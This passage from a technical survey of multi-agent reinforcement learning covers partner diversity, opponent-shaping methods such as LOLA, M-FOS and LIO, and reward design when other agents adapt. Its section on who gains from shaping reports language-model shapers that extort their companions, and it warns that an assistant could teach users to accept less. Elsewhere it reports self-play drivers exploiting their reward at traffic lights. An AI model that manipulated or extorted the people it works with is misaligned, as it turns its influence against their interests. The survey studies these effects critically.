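| Puts onions in the pot and delivers soup | Asymmetric Advantages | 297.7 | 300.1 |

HSP clearly outperformed FCP and two other population methods in seven of the ten pairings, and did about as well as the best of them in the other three. The largest gain came when the partner pursued a goal that no partner trained on the game's reward would pursue. When paired with models trained to imitate human players, in kitchens where onions were the only ingredient, HSP did little better than the other methods.

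Sixty volunteers also played with the agents, in five groups that each used one kitchen. They first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as highly as possible. They preferred the HSP agent by a clear margin. In Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already had some, which it did 1.41 times on average. When people chose onions, it scored 340.3 and the FCP agent scored 343.7, so preparing for partners who prefer tomatoes lowered its score very little.

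The HSP learner has to handle every partner with a single policy. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that such a learner tends to settle for a general policy that doesn't adapt much. Their agent uses a simple form of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe or intend, to choose among several specialised policies.

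To create partners, they add random bonuses and penalties for six events, such as picking up a plate or putting something on a counter, to the shared reward for delivering soup. They train ten pairs of cooks in this way and measure how similar any two pairs, A and B, are by swapping teammates:

- similarity = (score of A₁ with B₂ + score of B₁ with A₂) / (score of A₁ with A₂ + score of B₁ with B₂)

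If the original pairs score 200 and 160, and the mixed pairs score 90 each, the similarity is 180/360, or 0.5. An algorithm groups the pairs by similarity, and the researchers train one specialist for each group.

During a game, neural networks predict the partner's next task, such as fetching an onion. A general network has trained on all the groups, and each of the others on a single group. At every step, the program finds the group whose network's predictions have so far been closest to the general network's, and lets that group's specialist act.

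This agent matched or beat a single policy in six of seven kitchens when it could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when its view was restricted. In the hardest kitchen, Ni and colleagues varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75, and their agent gained more from the larger pools than the single policy did. The new partners in these tests were also simulated cooks with randomly drawn bonuses, so the results show that the agent can recognise new partners of the kind it trained with, but not how it would do with people.

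### One driver with many rewards

Training each companion separately takes a lot of computation when a scene contains a hundred road users. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple avoided this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) by training one network that receives its reward weights as an input. In their simulator, Gigaflow, this network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Distelzweig and colleagues later used reward weights as an input in the same way for their frozen drivers.

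Each road user receives rewards for reaching its goal and staying in its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. The simulator draws separate reward weights for each one, so some drive cautiously, others are likely to run a red light, and a few will drive against the traffic. The network receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users but not their goals or weights, so it has to handle any of these driving styles.

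This arrangement lets the designer compare rewards by changing one car's reward weights, leaving the other cars as they were, and seeing how the car does in the same traffic. The car needs no retraining if the new weights are within the range used in training. But the comparison leaves out how other drivers would adapt to the car's new style, as does any comparison in which the other agents are fixed.

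Training covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, with up to 150 road users in each world, and used no human data. The trained driver beat the best previous specialist on each of the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five of them, and attributed the rest to scenes that began with a collision or to the behaviour of the benchmark's own cars.

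They also report that a car travelled more than 3 million km on average between incidents, the equivalent of 17.5 years of driving. For this test, they gave every road user weights that put safety first, and reduced the random noise in the cars' movements. The figure therefore doesn't show how often one careful driver would have an incident in the mixed traffic it trained with.

Distelzweig and colleagues provide evidence that more training alone does not substitute for varied rewards. They trained planners by self-play on a fixed reward for 100 billion steps, and the planners still caused collisions at different rates among copies of themselves than among IDM cars. A more elaborate reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, made this gap larger.

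But varying the weights doesn't fix a badly designed reward. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trained drivers in a similar way on a detailed map of a real city. Changing the weights produced the intended range of driving styles. However, the drivers did worse than Gigaflow's on CARLA and Waymax, partly because they exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

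### Different degrees of concern for others

In these kitchens and on these roads, the weights apply mainly to events. A designer interested in social motives can instead vary how much each agent cares about the others' payoffs. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, did this with *social value orientation*, a measure from psychology of how a person would like to divide rewards with others. They express it as an angle. If agent i receives rᵢ and the others receive r̄ on average, the angle is θ = arctan(r̄/rᵢ). An agent with a target of 0° wants all the reward for itself, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means that everything goes to the others. At 75°, the others get about 3.7 times as much as the agent. In slightly different symbols, the reward used in training is:

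- uᵢ = rᵢ − λ · |θ_target − θ|

The constant λ sets how much the agent minds departing from its target.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, agents eat apples that grow back only while other apples remain nearby, so eating the last one destroys the patch. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. In some populations, all agents had the same target, while in others, the agents' targets came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. An equality score of 1 means every agent received the same reward, and 0 means one agent received all the reward.

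| Population | HarvestPatch: group return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: group return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |

When every agent was a complete altruist, most agents left the apples for others and a few specialised in eating them. This gave the highest total in HarvestPatch, but very unequal shares. The mixed populations with a mean of 75° shared more evenly in both games and had by far the highest total in Cleanup. Across all populations, the median agent's return was also higher in the mixed ones, at 27.8 compared with 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 compared with 4.2 in Cleanup.

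It's hard to tell how much of this comes from the mixture itself. The most successful mixed populations, at 75°, had no uniform counterpart, because the uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, the differences in total return are small compared with the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations with high targets, a wider spread was associated with a slightly higher median return in HarvestPatch (p = 0.03 for the interaction), but there was no clear effect of this kind in Cleanup (p = 0.30). McKee and colleagues also measured these returns within the populations where the agents had trained, so a designer who wants an agent to work well with unfamiliar agents would still have to test it outside its own population.

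### Friends, strangers and uncertainty

An agent in McKee and colleagues' populations keeps the same target throughout. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) instead randomly resets how much the agents care about one another's payoffs in each episode, and leaves them partly unsure of the result. The program first divides the agents into random groups, which may contain only one agent. It then gives each agent a random share of every group member's payoff, including its own, and scales that agent's shares to add up to 1. For example, if an agent in a pair draws 0.8 for itself and 0.4 for the other, its reward is two thirds of its own payoff plus one third of the other's.

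The agents see these shares only through random noise, and the amount of noise differs for each agent and each relationship. Each agent also sees how noisy its information is. Baker's idea is that an agent unsure whether another is a friend has to judge by what the other does. In the test, every agent's reward is its own payoff and there is no noise, so any cooperation has to come from habits learned in training.

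Baker tried this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, it gets 4 and the other gets −2. An agent gains from cooperating in a single round if it gives the other's payoff more than half the weight of its own. Two agents share a group in half of the episodes, and an agent's random shares meet this condition in three quarters of those cases. Roughly three agents in eight therefore have a reason to cooperate even if no later rounds follow, and a learner is likely to meet both cooperators and defectors.

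Agents trained only on their own payoffs ended up always defecting, but Baker's agents learned to cooperate with one another. They also defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This is reciprocity, like that of the companion in the first section that copied the learner's last move. The uncertainty was important, because reciprocity never emerged when teammates shared rewards equally and every agent knew who its teammates were. Reciprocity also depended on giving agents unequal information and having them play past versions of themselves during training.

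In the three-agent game, two agents played each round while the third watched. Baker kept one agent out until the last round, then paired it with a program it had observed. The agent defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so it had learned to take reputation into account. Agents trained without uncertainty never learned this.

Baker's agents also formed alliances, sometimes at another agent's expense. In Oasis, a simulated world with enough food for only two of three agents, Baker's agents survived longer on average than agents trained on their own payoffs. But in some versions one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had teamed up and mostly kept it away from the food. A designer who wants an agent to treat outsiders well would have to measure this treatment separately from the average payoff.

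### What the distribution leaves out

A designer who draws companions' rewards at random replaces the unknown response map with a guess about what companions want. In the stag hunt, the designer had the right motives in the wrong proportions. A distribution can also omit a motive that matters. Baker drew only positive shares, so no agent wanted another to do badly. Baker later added agents with such antisocial preferences and found that reputation emerged much more reliably.

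*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* proves that for any fixed human policy, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. This is weaker than it sounds, because a reward that is always zero satisfies it. Every policy is equally good under that reward, so training on it would not favor the human policy. The proof also doesn't cover people who adapt to the learner. In practice, HSP covers only the motives that its list of events can express, and the paper acknowledges that choosing the events requires knowledge of the task. For example, a partner given a bonus for blocking would at first act like the people who got in the way of Carroll and colleagues' agent out of curiosity, but a curious person may stop once they know how the agent reacts.

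The same problem arises in traffic. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same bicycle model as its cars and receive their goals in the same way. It instead gives each type its own dynamics, rewards and goals. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It adds a reward for driving like a model trained on human data, which narrows the range of behaviour to what people do. Distelzweig and colleagues observe that without such data, the designer has to search for a good distribution of rewards instead of adjusting a single reward.

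A builder can get some idea of how much an omission matters by deliberately leaving one term out of the partners' rewards during training, then testing the learner with partners who care about that term. If the learner copes, it may also cope with other motives the builder didn't think of. If it fails, the builder has reason to widen the distribution of rewards. However, HSP's varied partners made training less stable, so the learner needed more games in each update.

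Training on a distribution that matches today's companions still means treating their motives as fixed. Suppose that half of the hare hunters in the deployed stag hunt have no bonus for hare, and hunt it only because earlier partners failed to hunt stag with them. A learner that recognises them as hare hunters and hunts hare too gets 3 from each. If it had kept hunting stag for a few rounds, they might have learned to join it, and the learner and its partner would then each get 4.

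## Taking account of how the other agents learn

Suppose the learner meets a hare hunter who would join it after two failed stag hunts. In those two rounds the learner gets 0 instead of 3, and in every later round it gets 4 instead of 3, so it breaks even after six more rounds. An ordinary learning algorithm tends to miss this opportunity, because it treats the companion's policy as given when it updates its own. If the companion learns between episodes, the gain also comes in later episodes, which the algorithm doesn't count.

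In *opponent shaping*, the learner estimates how its behaviour will change what the companion learns, and favours behaviour that changes the companion to the learner's advantage. "Opponent" here means any other learning agent, including a partner. Unlike freezing the companion, shaping lets it keep adapting to the learner.

### One step ahead

The first such method for reinforcement learning was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ¹ be the numbers that determine the learner's policy, such as its network weights, and let θ² be those that determine the companion's. Let V¹ and V² be their expected total discounted rewards, each of which depends on both θ¹ and θ². The gradient ∇₁ of a quantity gives the direction in which a small change to θ¹ raises it fastest, and ∇₂ does the same for θ².

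A *naive learner* takes a step of size δ up its own gradient:

- θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹

LOLA assumes that the companion is about to take a naive step too, of size η:

- Δθ² = η ∇₂V²

The learner therefore tries to maximise its reward after that step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²). For a small step, this is approximately:

- V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹

The learner can influence Δθ², because the companion learns from games that the learner takes part in. Foerster and colleagues differentiate with respect to θ¹, ignoring the way ∇₂V¹ itself varies with θ¹, and get the LOLA update:

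- θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The term δ ∇₁V¹ is the naive step. In the last term, ∇₂V¹ measures how a change in the companion's policy would affect the learner's reward, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how a change in the learner's policy would change the companion's learning. If the learner can't influence the companion's learning, or has nothing to gain from doing so, the last term is zero and LOLA becomes naive learning.

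Suppose, for example, that the learner picks a number x and gets y − x²/2, while the companion picks y and gets xy − y²/2. The companion's gradient is x − y, so it gradually moves y towards x. A naive learner treats y as fixed, so it only minimises the penalty x²/2 and settles on x = 0. The companion then moves y to 0 as well, and both get 0.

A learner that anticipates its companion's step of size η instead maximises y + η(x − y) − x²/2, which is highest at x = η.

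| Step size the learner anticipates | x | Learner's payoff once y = x | Companion's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Since y ends up equal to x, the learner can get at most 0.5, at x = 1. Anticipating a step of 0.5 falls short because the companion keeps taking steps after that. If the learner looked two such steps ahead, it would choose x = 0.75 and get about 0.469. If it anticipates a step of 2 when the companion's real steps are smaller, it gives up too much reward for influence and does no better than if it had ignored the companion.

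The learner's reward function is the same in every row, but the companion ends up in four different places. A designer who compares two rewards therefore has to train both learners with the same learning rule. The designer can also anticipate responses when choosing the reward, which is a separate problem.

### Tit-for-tat from self-interest

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

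Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, which is close to constant defection, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for the naive learners. An agent playing tit-for-tat copies the other agent's last move, as the companion in the first section did with the learner. This suits a LOLA agent because the other agent's next learning step then moves it towards cooperation. When the agents estimated the gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17.

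The researchers also used the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, whereas about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. These LOLA agents had access to each other's network weights. When they had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour, the share fell to about 60%, so much of the cooperation depended on information that an agent wouldn't normally have.

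### Shaping over many updates

LOLA looks only one step ahead and needs to differentiate through the companion's learning rule. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, avoid both limitations with a method called M-FOS, which treats the companion's whole course of learning as one long game:

1. The program gives both agents new starting policies.
2. The agents play an episode, and the companion updates its policy by its own learning rule.
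3. A *meta-policy* chooses the learner's policy for the next episode.
4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3 (100 in the prisoner's dilemma), the program adjusts the meta-policy to increase the learner's total reward over all the episodes, then returns to step 1.

The meta-policy learns by trial and error how the companion reacts, so it doesn't need the companion's gradients. It takes the companion's current policy as input in the prisoner's dilemma, but only a record of past play in the Coin Game. Lu and colleagues compared the methods using the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as the LOLA paper.

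| Learner | Companion | Learner's average | Companion's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often enough, then alternated between exploiting it and defecting outright. The learner ended up with less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the learner's gradient steps, which were too small for it to reach the best response before M-FOS changed its policy again.

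The result against LOLA is less certain. Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy with two optimisation methods and reported the better result, the −0.73 from a genetic algorithm. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, M-FOS and LOLA scored almost the same, at −1.03 and −1.02.

### From extortion to cooperation

When its companion always played a best response, M-FOS also learned a strategy that game theorists call *extortion*. An extortionist cooperates just often enough that the other player does best by cooperating, but keeps the larger share of the gains. It is therefore surprising that two M-FOS agents cooperated with each other. Lu and colleagues got this result by training each agent mostly with naive learners at first and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents.

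*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why this order works. Training with naive learners teaches an agent to extort, which at least gets it out of mutual defection. When two extorting agents then train together, each makes cooperation rewarding for the other, so both learn to cooperate more. Training in a mixed group of naive and shaping agents combines both effects and leads to stable cooperation. A group of only shaping agents stays in mutual defection because none of them can observe another agent learning.

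The same account explains why LOLA agents cooperate if they look a few steps ahead but do badly if they look many steps ahead. Over a short look-ahead, the companion each agent imagines stays close to the real one, which is also a LOLA agent, but over a long look-ahead it turns into a naive learner that doesn't exist, and each agent tries to extort it. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a new naive learner against one of these long-look-ahead policies, the policy did extort it.

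They also corrected the way shaping methods assign credit. A companion usually updates its policy after a batch of B games played in parallel, so an action in one game affects what happens later in all of them. Their method, COALA-PG, credits the action accordingly:

- credit = (1/B) · (the learner's remaining reward in this game + its reward in all later games across the batch)

M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments with sampled games and a large network, groups trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting, while groups trained with COALA-PG cooperated.

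More recent work suggests that agents can learn to shape their opponents without a special algorithm. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents whose networks take in the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and the rest against fixed opponents, each defined by five random probabilities. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the opponent's moves and adapt during the game.

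Because the agents adapt within a game, other agents can extort them, as they could the naive learners in earlier work. Weis and colleagues tested this in stages. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt to the fixed opponents, then trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two such extortionists trained together, they moved towards cooperation. Training with the full mixture of opponents also led to cooperation, both with the researchers' own algorithm and with a standard one. The agents ended up defecting if they trained only with each other or were told whom they were facing.

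The fixed opponents resemble the companions with random rewards in the last section, and uncertainty plays a similar role here to the one it plays in Baker's experiments. A builder who already trains with a varied pool could therefore try this with little extra effort by adding a second learner. But Weis and colleagues report results only for the prisoner's dilemma, so it is an open question whether the same pressures lead to cooperation in a richer world.

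### Rewarding actions according to the history

*Advantage Alignment*, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) present in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplifies the mathematics of shaping. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is for an agent than what the agent would get on average in that situation. Let Aₜ be the learner's advantage at step t and Bₜ the companion's. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the rule for any number of agents. With a single companion, the learner trains on this adjusted advantage:

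- A*ₜ = Aₜ + βγ · (Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) Aₖ) · Bₜ

The sum measures how well the learner has done so far, weighting recent steps most, and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose an action costs the learner 1 and benefits the companion by 2, and βγ is 0.5. If the sum is 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.5 · 2 · 2 = 1, so training makes the action more likely. If the sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −3, and training makes it less likely. The learner learns to return favours and to withhold them after bad treatment, although its reward function does not include the companion's benefit.

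Duque and colleagues prove that earlier shaping methods implicitly perform Advantage Alignment. Its simpler rule makes shaping practical for larger models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary multi-agent training drove language models towards greedy play in every social dilemma tested, and chose Advantage Alignment to train them to cooperate without being easy to exploit.

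### Paying the companions

A learner can also influence what its companions learn by paying them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, give each agent an incentive function, a second network that observes the others' actions and decides how much reward to send each of them. Their method, LIO, trains it as follows:

1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its own reward plus any payments.
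2. Each agent updates its policy on that total.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward from the game in the new episode, minus a charge for the payments it made in the first one.

A reward given to another agent has its effect only after the recipient has learned from it, so LIO measures that effect in the second episode. It therefore uses the recipient's actual update, whereas LOLA uses a predicted one. A LIO agent also doesn't need to use its own actions to influence the other agent, whereas a LOLA agent has to do so through the way it plays.

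Yang and colleagues designed the Escape Room game to require such payments. An agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The highest possible total is 9 with two agents and one needed at the lever, and 8 with three agents and two needed.

LIO agents came close to both totals over 20 runs. Independent learners that couldn't reward each other ended with negative totals. Learners that could send rewards as an ordinary action succeeded in some runs and failed in others, whether they used standard reinforcement learning or LOLA. In a version where only one agent could use the door, a LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner found the solution in 2 of 20 runs, while LIO found it reliably. Researchers have since solved larger rooms. *IQ-Flow* (2023) reports reaching the best possible total of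 28 in a room with five agents where two were needed at the lever.

The totals don't show who benefits. In the version with one exit, the agent at the lever ended up with a negative reward on average. The payments had to exceed its cost of 1 only until it formed the habit of pulling the lever. After that, it explored so little that it kept pulling even when the payments no longer covered the cost. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents cooperated, but a LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner paid the learner to cooperate and then defected itself.

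The prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, shows why this is attractive. A learner that defects can make cooperation worthwhile for its companion by giving it slightly more than 1. The learner keeps almost 4, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, and the companion gets only slightly more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in their version of the game, but the proof assumes that an agent loses nothing by rewarding the other. They also found training sensitive to the size of the penalty for giving rewards. If it is too high, the agents stop giving rewards before they can learn what those rewards achieve.

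### Wrong models and rival shapers

A shaping learner must be given, or must learn, a way to predict how its companions will respond. This is easier in a simulation, because the designer built the companions and can give the learner access to their rewards and gradients. LIO agents can also estimate their companions' policies from behaviour, but they still need access to the companions' rewards, and this version learned more slowly. M-FOS needs neither rewards nor gradients, but it requires observing the companion learn from scratch many times.

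A designer can be less sure that the agents the learner meets later will learn in the same way. People don't update by gradient steps of a known size, and a designer can't reset their habits and try again. In the last row of the x and y table, the learner overestimates its influence and loses all the benefit of shaping. A designer could vary the companions' learning rules and step sizes during training, much as other designers vary their rewards.

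A learner's model of its companion is also wrong if the companion is trying to shape the learner too. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant", because each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and lose 100 each if neither swerves. Lu and colleagues found that two naive learners averaged about 0, while two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, because each kept going straight, trying to force the other to swerve.

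Less dramatic games can have the same problem. In an invented example, two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production is free. Two naive learners each produce 4 units and earn 16. If one firm uses LOLA with η = 0.5, it learns to produce 6 units because its rival will cut back to 3, and they earn 18 and 9. If both use LOLA, each produces 4.8 units and earns only 11.52. A firm earns more with LOLA whichever rule its rival uses, so the choice of learning rule is a prisoner's dilemma.

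Foerster and colleagues found a better result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both agents gain when both switch to LOLA. Mixed training is the best-supported remedy for rival shapers, but the evidence comes mainly from that game and from CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup that Meulemans and colleagues used. A builder who gives several agents a shaping rule should therefore first check that they do better together than naive learners would.

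### Who gains from shaping

The more serious objection is that shaping aims to raise the shaper's reward, even if this harms the companion. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) show that shaping between language models can either harm or help the companion. They trained pairs of small Gemma models to play 20-round games. The companion updated its weights after every game. The shaper updated only after five games, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, which gave it information about how the companion was changing.

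A simple way to tell extortion from help is to compare the companion's payoff with the payoff it gets when paired with a naive learner. The studies use different payoff scales, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Shaper | Game | Companion's payoff beside a naive learner | Beside the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Prisoner's dilemma | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| M-FOS | Prisoner's dilemma | −1.98 | −2.14 |
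| Gemma | Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Gemma | Chicken | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| Gemma | Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 |
| Gemma, with a bonus for mutual cooperation | Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, the shaper had no reason to harm its companion, and its influence solved the coordination problem that left most naive pairs hunting hare. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 a round while its companion got almost nothing. The companion could have got at least 1 a round by always defecting, so the result reflects one small model's weak learning as much as the shaper's strength. Garcia Segura and colleagues list the small model and the simple games as limitations.

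The last row shows that the designer can redirect shaping by changing the reward. When the shaper received extra reward for mutual cooperation, it led its companion to cooperate. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but found that this shifted the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and the companion defects. A shaper rewarded for the total has little reason to insist on fair treatment.

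Defenders of shaping can also point out that even a selfish shaper sometimes benefits its companions. A naive learner did better when paired with a LOLA agent than with another naive learner. In CleanUp-lite, naive learners paired with COALA-PG agents did more than their share of the cleaning, but still earned more reward than with agents trained by the other methods.

A shaper's cooperation is not evidence that it cares about others. After the same training with the same reward, Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperated with one another but extorted naive learners. A person who slowly adapts to an AI system is more like a naive learner than like another shaper, and an assistant could use the same skill to teach a simulated user to be satisfied with less. A designer who sees shaping agents cooperate in training should therefore also pair them with companions that learn slowly and never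 retaliate, and measure what those companions get.

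## Searching for a reward when the other agents respond to it

A shaping learner anticipates how its companions will adapt to its policy, and a designer choosing the learner's reward has a similar problem. The designer can pick a reward, let every agent adapt, measure the learner's material payoff and revise the reward. But each revision also changes how the companions behave, so the earlier measurements may no longer apply.

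### A search inside a search

Write p_R for the policy that the learner ends up with when it trains on reward R. The companions end up with behaviour C(R), as before. The designer's problem then has an outer level and an inner level:

- outer level: choose R to make J(p_R, C(R)) as large as possible
- inner level: for that R, train until p_R is the learner's best response to C(R), and each companion's policy is a best response to the other agents under its own reward

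*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) uses the term *incentive design* for the general problem of setting up a game so that its equilibrium suits the designer. The equilibrium is a constraint because the designer can choose the reward but not the behaviour that follows from it.

The designer has to solve the inner level again for each candidate, since both p_R and C(R) depend on R. Each solution should start from the same policies. Suppose copies of a learner in the stag hunt start by hunting stag 40% of the time. With w = 1, they learn to hunt stag and get 4 each. To save computation, the designer continues the same run with w = 0. The copies already hunt stag, so they keep doing it and still get 4 each, which makes w = 0 look as good as w = 1. If they had trained with w = 0 from the original starting point, they would have got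 2 each.

A fair search is therefore expensive. Twenty candidate rewards with five random seeds each take a hundred complete training runs.

Making small improvements to a reward may not lead to the best one. Thoma and colleagues point out that as a designer changes a game, some of its equilibria can disappear and new ones appear, so the outcome can change abruptly. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a leader who sets incentives for two followers. The leader receives 6 if the followers reach one combination of states, 5 for either of two others, and nothing for the rest. The leader's objective has several stationary points, where small changes to the incentives bring no improvement. A search that moves in small steps can stop at a poor stationary point, so a builder should start it from several different rewards.

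### Stable rewards and optimal rewards

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study learners whose policies change their own environment, as when a recommender system changes its users' habits. They call a policy *performatively stable* if it is the best policy in the environment that it produces. A *performatively optimal* policy is one that earns the most after the environment has responded. Their definitions are about policies, but the same distinction applies to rewards:

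- R is stable if no other reward would give a higher material payoff among the companions C(R).
- R is optimal if no other reward R′ would give a higher material payoff among its own companions C(R′).

Mandal and colleagues show the difference with two actions, a and b. If the learner chooses a with probability θ, then a gives a reward of 1/2 − εθ and b gives 1/2 + εθ, for a small positive ε. Always choosing b is stable, because both actions then give 1/2 and the learner gains nothing by switching. But choosing a with probability 1/4 is optimal, with an average reward of 1/2 + ε/8. The learner loses a little whenever it chooses a, but this raises the reward for b, which it chooses more often. A learner that ignored its own influence would see that b now gives more, switch to b entirely and lose the extra ε/8.

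A designer who keeps revising a reward to suit the other agents' current behavior can move further from a stable reward each time, as an invented example shows. When the learner's companions cooperate at rate c, the best weight for the learner to put on their payoffs is 0.9 − 1.5c. But when the learner uses weight w, the companions come to cooperate at rate 0.8w. The designer starts with w = 0.5, so c becomes 0.4 and the best weight becomes 0.3. Once the designer switches to 0.3 and the companions adjust, the best weight becomes 0.54. Further revisions give 0.25 and then about 0.60. The stable weight is 0.9/2.2, or about 0.41, but each revision lands on the other side of it, 1.2 times as far away as before. If the designer moves only halfway to the apparent best weight each time, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.40 to 0.41 and settles there.

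Whether 0.41 is also optimal depends on how much the learner gains from its companions' cooperation. Suppose the learner's material payoff is 1.1c − (w − 0.9 + 1.5c)², which is consistent with the best weights above.

| Weight w | Payoff among the companions from w = 0.5 | Cooperation after the companions adapt | Payoff after they adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
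| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The designer started at the optimal weight but moved away from it because 0.3 looked better among the existing companions. Moving halfway each time makes the search converge, but to the stable weight, which scores 0.36, compared with 0.40 for the optimal weight. To find the optimal weight, the designer has to compare candidates by the last column.

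*Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced stable points for systems whose predictions change the data they predict, shows that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough. The threshold it gives is tight, so the guarantee doesn't extend to stronger responses. Mandal and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. They subtract a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖² from the learner's objective, where d records how often the policy takes each action in each state. This discourages the learner from concentrating on a few states and actions, so its policy changes less abruptly. Retraining converges if:

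- λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

Here S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly the rewards and the transitions respond to a change in d. With ten states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and ε_p = 0, the condition requires λ to exceed about 76,000, which would far outweigh any reward of ordinary size.

Retraining can converge even when the condition fails. Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a small grid world where one agent steered towards a goal and others could override its moves at a penalty to themselves. With λ = 1, it reached a stable policy when the other agents responded smoothly, but not when a small change in the learner's policy could make them switch abruptly. Even with smoother responses, it converged only if λ was large enough. Companions in a social simulation can also respond abruptly. In the stag hunt, they switch from hare to stag once w passes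 a threshold, and no finite ε_r or ε_p can describe that jump.

Later papers relax different parts of this approach:

- *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) considers environments that take time to adjust, and deploys the same policy several times before retraining. In a simulation, this corresponds to giving the companions longer to adapt before each revision.
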